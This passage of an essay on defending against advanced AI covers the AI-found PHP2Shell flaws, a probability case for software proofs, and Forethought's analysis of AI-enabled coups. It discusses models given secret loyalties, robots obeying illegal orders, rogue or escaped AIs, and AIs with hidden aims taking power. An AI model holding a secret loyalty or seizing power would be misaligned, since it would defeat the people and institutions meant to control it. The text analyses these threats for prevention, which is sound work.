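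Most software has no such proofs, so serious flaws can remain in it. On 21 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. A stranger could have used them to run programs on a website's server without logging in. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that security researchers found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI's and Google's models, and that OpenAI said AI had found the problem before attackers did.

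Finding it first didn't give the defenders much time, because word leaked before the fixes were ready. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release, and Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) reports that several security companies also saw early attempts. Many website operators spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell whether they had installed it. The US National Security Agency issued a warning (Jacobson, 2026, *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw*), and organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

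The disaster that many people feared didn't come at first. By 26 October, according to SC Media UK, attackers had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. It is hard to tell whether the threat was exaggerated or the rush to fix it worked. Sandle (2026), in *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity's new AI paradox*, concludes that finding flaws is becoming easier than fixing them. AI can search a program in hours, but somebody still has to update each of millions of servers, and some of the owners are away.

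A simple calculation shows why proofs may be better than a faster search. Suppose an important program has 20 serious flaws, and the defenders' AI finds each one with a probability of 95 percent. If these chances are independent, at least one flaw remains with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A superintelligence that could find every flaw would therefore have a way into the program nearly two times out of three. To reduce that chance to 2 percent, the defenders would have to find each flaw 99.9 percent of the time. A proof that the program contains no flaws of a certain type rules them all out at once, including any that only a superintelligence would have noticed.

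Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can search their own code for flaws before releasing it, and a flaw they fix everywhere stays fixed. They can also use AI for defence beyond software, such as designing vaccines sooner or recognising fraud. Carlsmith adds that ordinary, well-behaved AIs could take up the opportunities that a rogue AI would need. If thousands of honest AIs already did cheap freelance work, a rogue one would find it harder to earn enough to rent chips.

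This is the most hopeful answer to the claim that only a superintelligence can stop another. But a vaccine needs factories and people willing to take it, and no small program can check that a piece of political advice is honest. Hardening the whole world would also take years, and attackers would have access to AI in the meantime.

### Who would command the defending AI?

Defenders can gain time if they get the best AI before attackers do. Anthropic tried this with a programme called Glasswing, which gave organisations that protect critical systems early access to a model with much stronger hacking skills. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the EA Forum, calls the programme a useful precedent but notes a drawback, which is that a few people at a private company decided who could prepare for a threat that might be as serious as an attack by a state.

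The danger of misuse grows with the strength of the defence. An AI that could stop a rogue superintelligence anywhere might need to enter other people's networks, shut down their data centres and disable their robots. Whoever gave it orders could use the same abilities against a parliament or a neighbouring country. A president or a chief executive would then hold the decisive physical power that the defence was meant to keep from an AI.

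The most detailed study of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways. Leaders could replace staff with AIs that are loyal only to them. Somebody inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which those models could pass on to the models they help build. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack the army's robots. They might not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

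A coup could happen without anyone planning it from the start. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a hostile rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never decide what they should do if the two conflict. Later, the head of state gives an illegal order and some of the robots carry it out. *AI Integrity* (2026) adds that AI executives could face unprecedented temptation to build in secret loyalties if their systems suddenly became much more capable. It cites Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as examples of what people do when they have power without accountability.

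A coup may not be necessary. In a podcast episode described by Qureshi, Forethought's Rose Hadshar worries that a small group with a vast AI workforce could get around checks and balances, which developed over centuries to work at human speed. Elections might continue but matter less and less.

Some people might accept a human takeover as the lesser evil. In *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Forethought's report, one reader considered the assumption that a human takeover would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. If the chance of an AI takeover is 20 percent and a human dictator would reduce it to zero, the expected loss is 20 percent of everything of value without the dictator and 10 percent with one, so the dictator looks like the better option.

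Another participant replied that a coup would probably make an AI takeover easier. Most people would oppose the plotters, so the plotters would have few people to check their AIs and would have to trust the AIs instead. If those AIs secretly had other aims, they could take power for themselves. This reply seems right, and it undermines the assumption that a dictator would reduce the risk to zero. The post's author has also argued that world rule by one person might be even worse than rule by an AI.

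Forethought mostly proposes dividing power. It wants AI companies to share their most capable systems with several independent organisations and to let outsiders check models for secret loyalties. It also says that armies should buy AI from more than one supplier, and that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but thinks this would be harder if they were already in place and widely supported.

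Dividing power helps only if the parts are really separate. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that it works only when no single coalition can block every route by which people could regain control. Suppose a president misuses a defending AI, and there are three ways to stop it:

- a court orders the data-centre operator to switch it off
- soldiers and the power company cut its electricity
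- parliament turns to a rival company's AI

To block all three routes, the president needs at least three allies, one from each: the court or the operator, the soldiers or the power company, and parliament or the rival. But if the rival's AI runs in the same operator's data centres, the operator can block two of the routes, and the president needs only the operator and the power company. Mathematicians call finding the smallest such group of allies a hitting-set problem. A country could therefore have six institutions watching its AI and still lose control of it if two of them side with the president.

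Sharing the defending AI more widely is also risky, because each organisation that receives a copy is another place where someone could steal it or it could escape. The trade-off is much milder for defences that nobody has to command. Anyone can check a published proof that software is secure, and the software protects everyone who installs it, including people the government dislikes. By contrast, an AI that hunts for rogue copies on other people's computers needs someone to tell it which copies are rogue.
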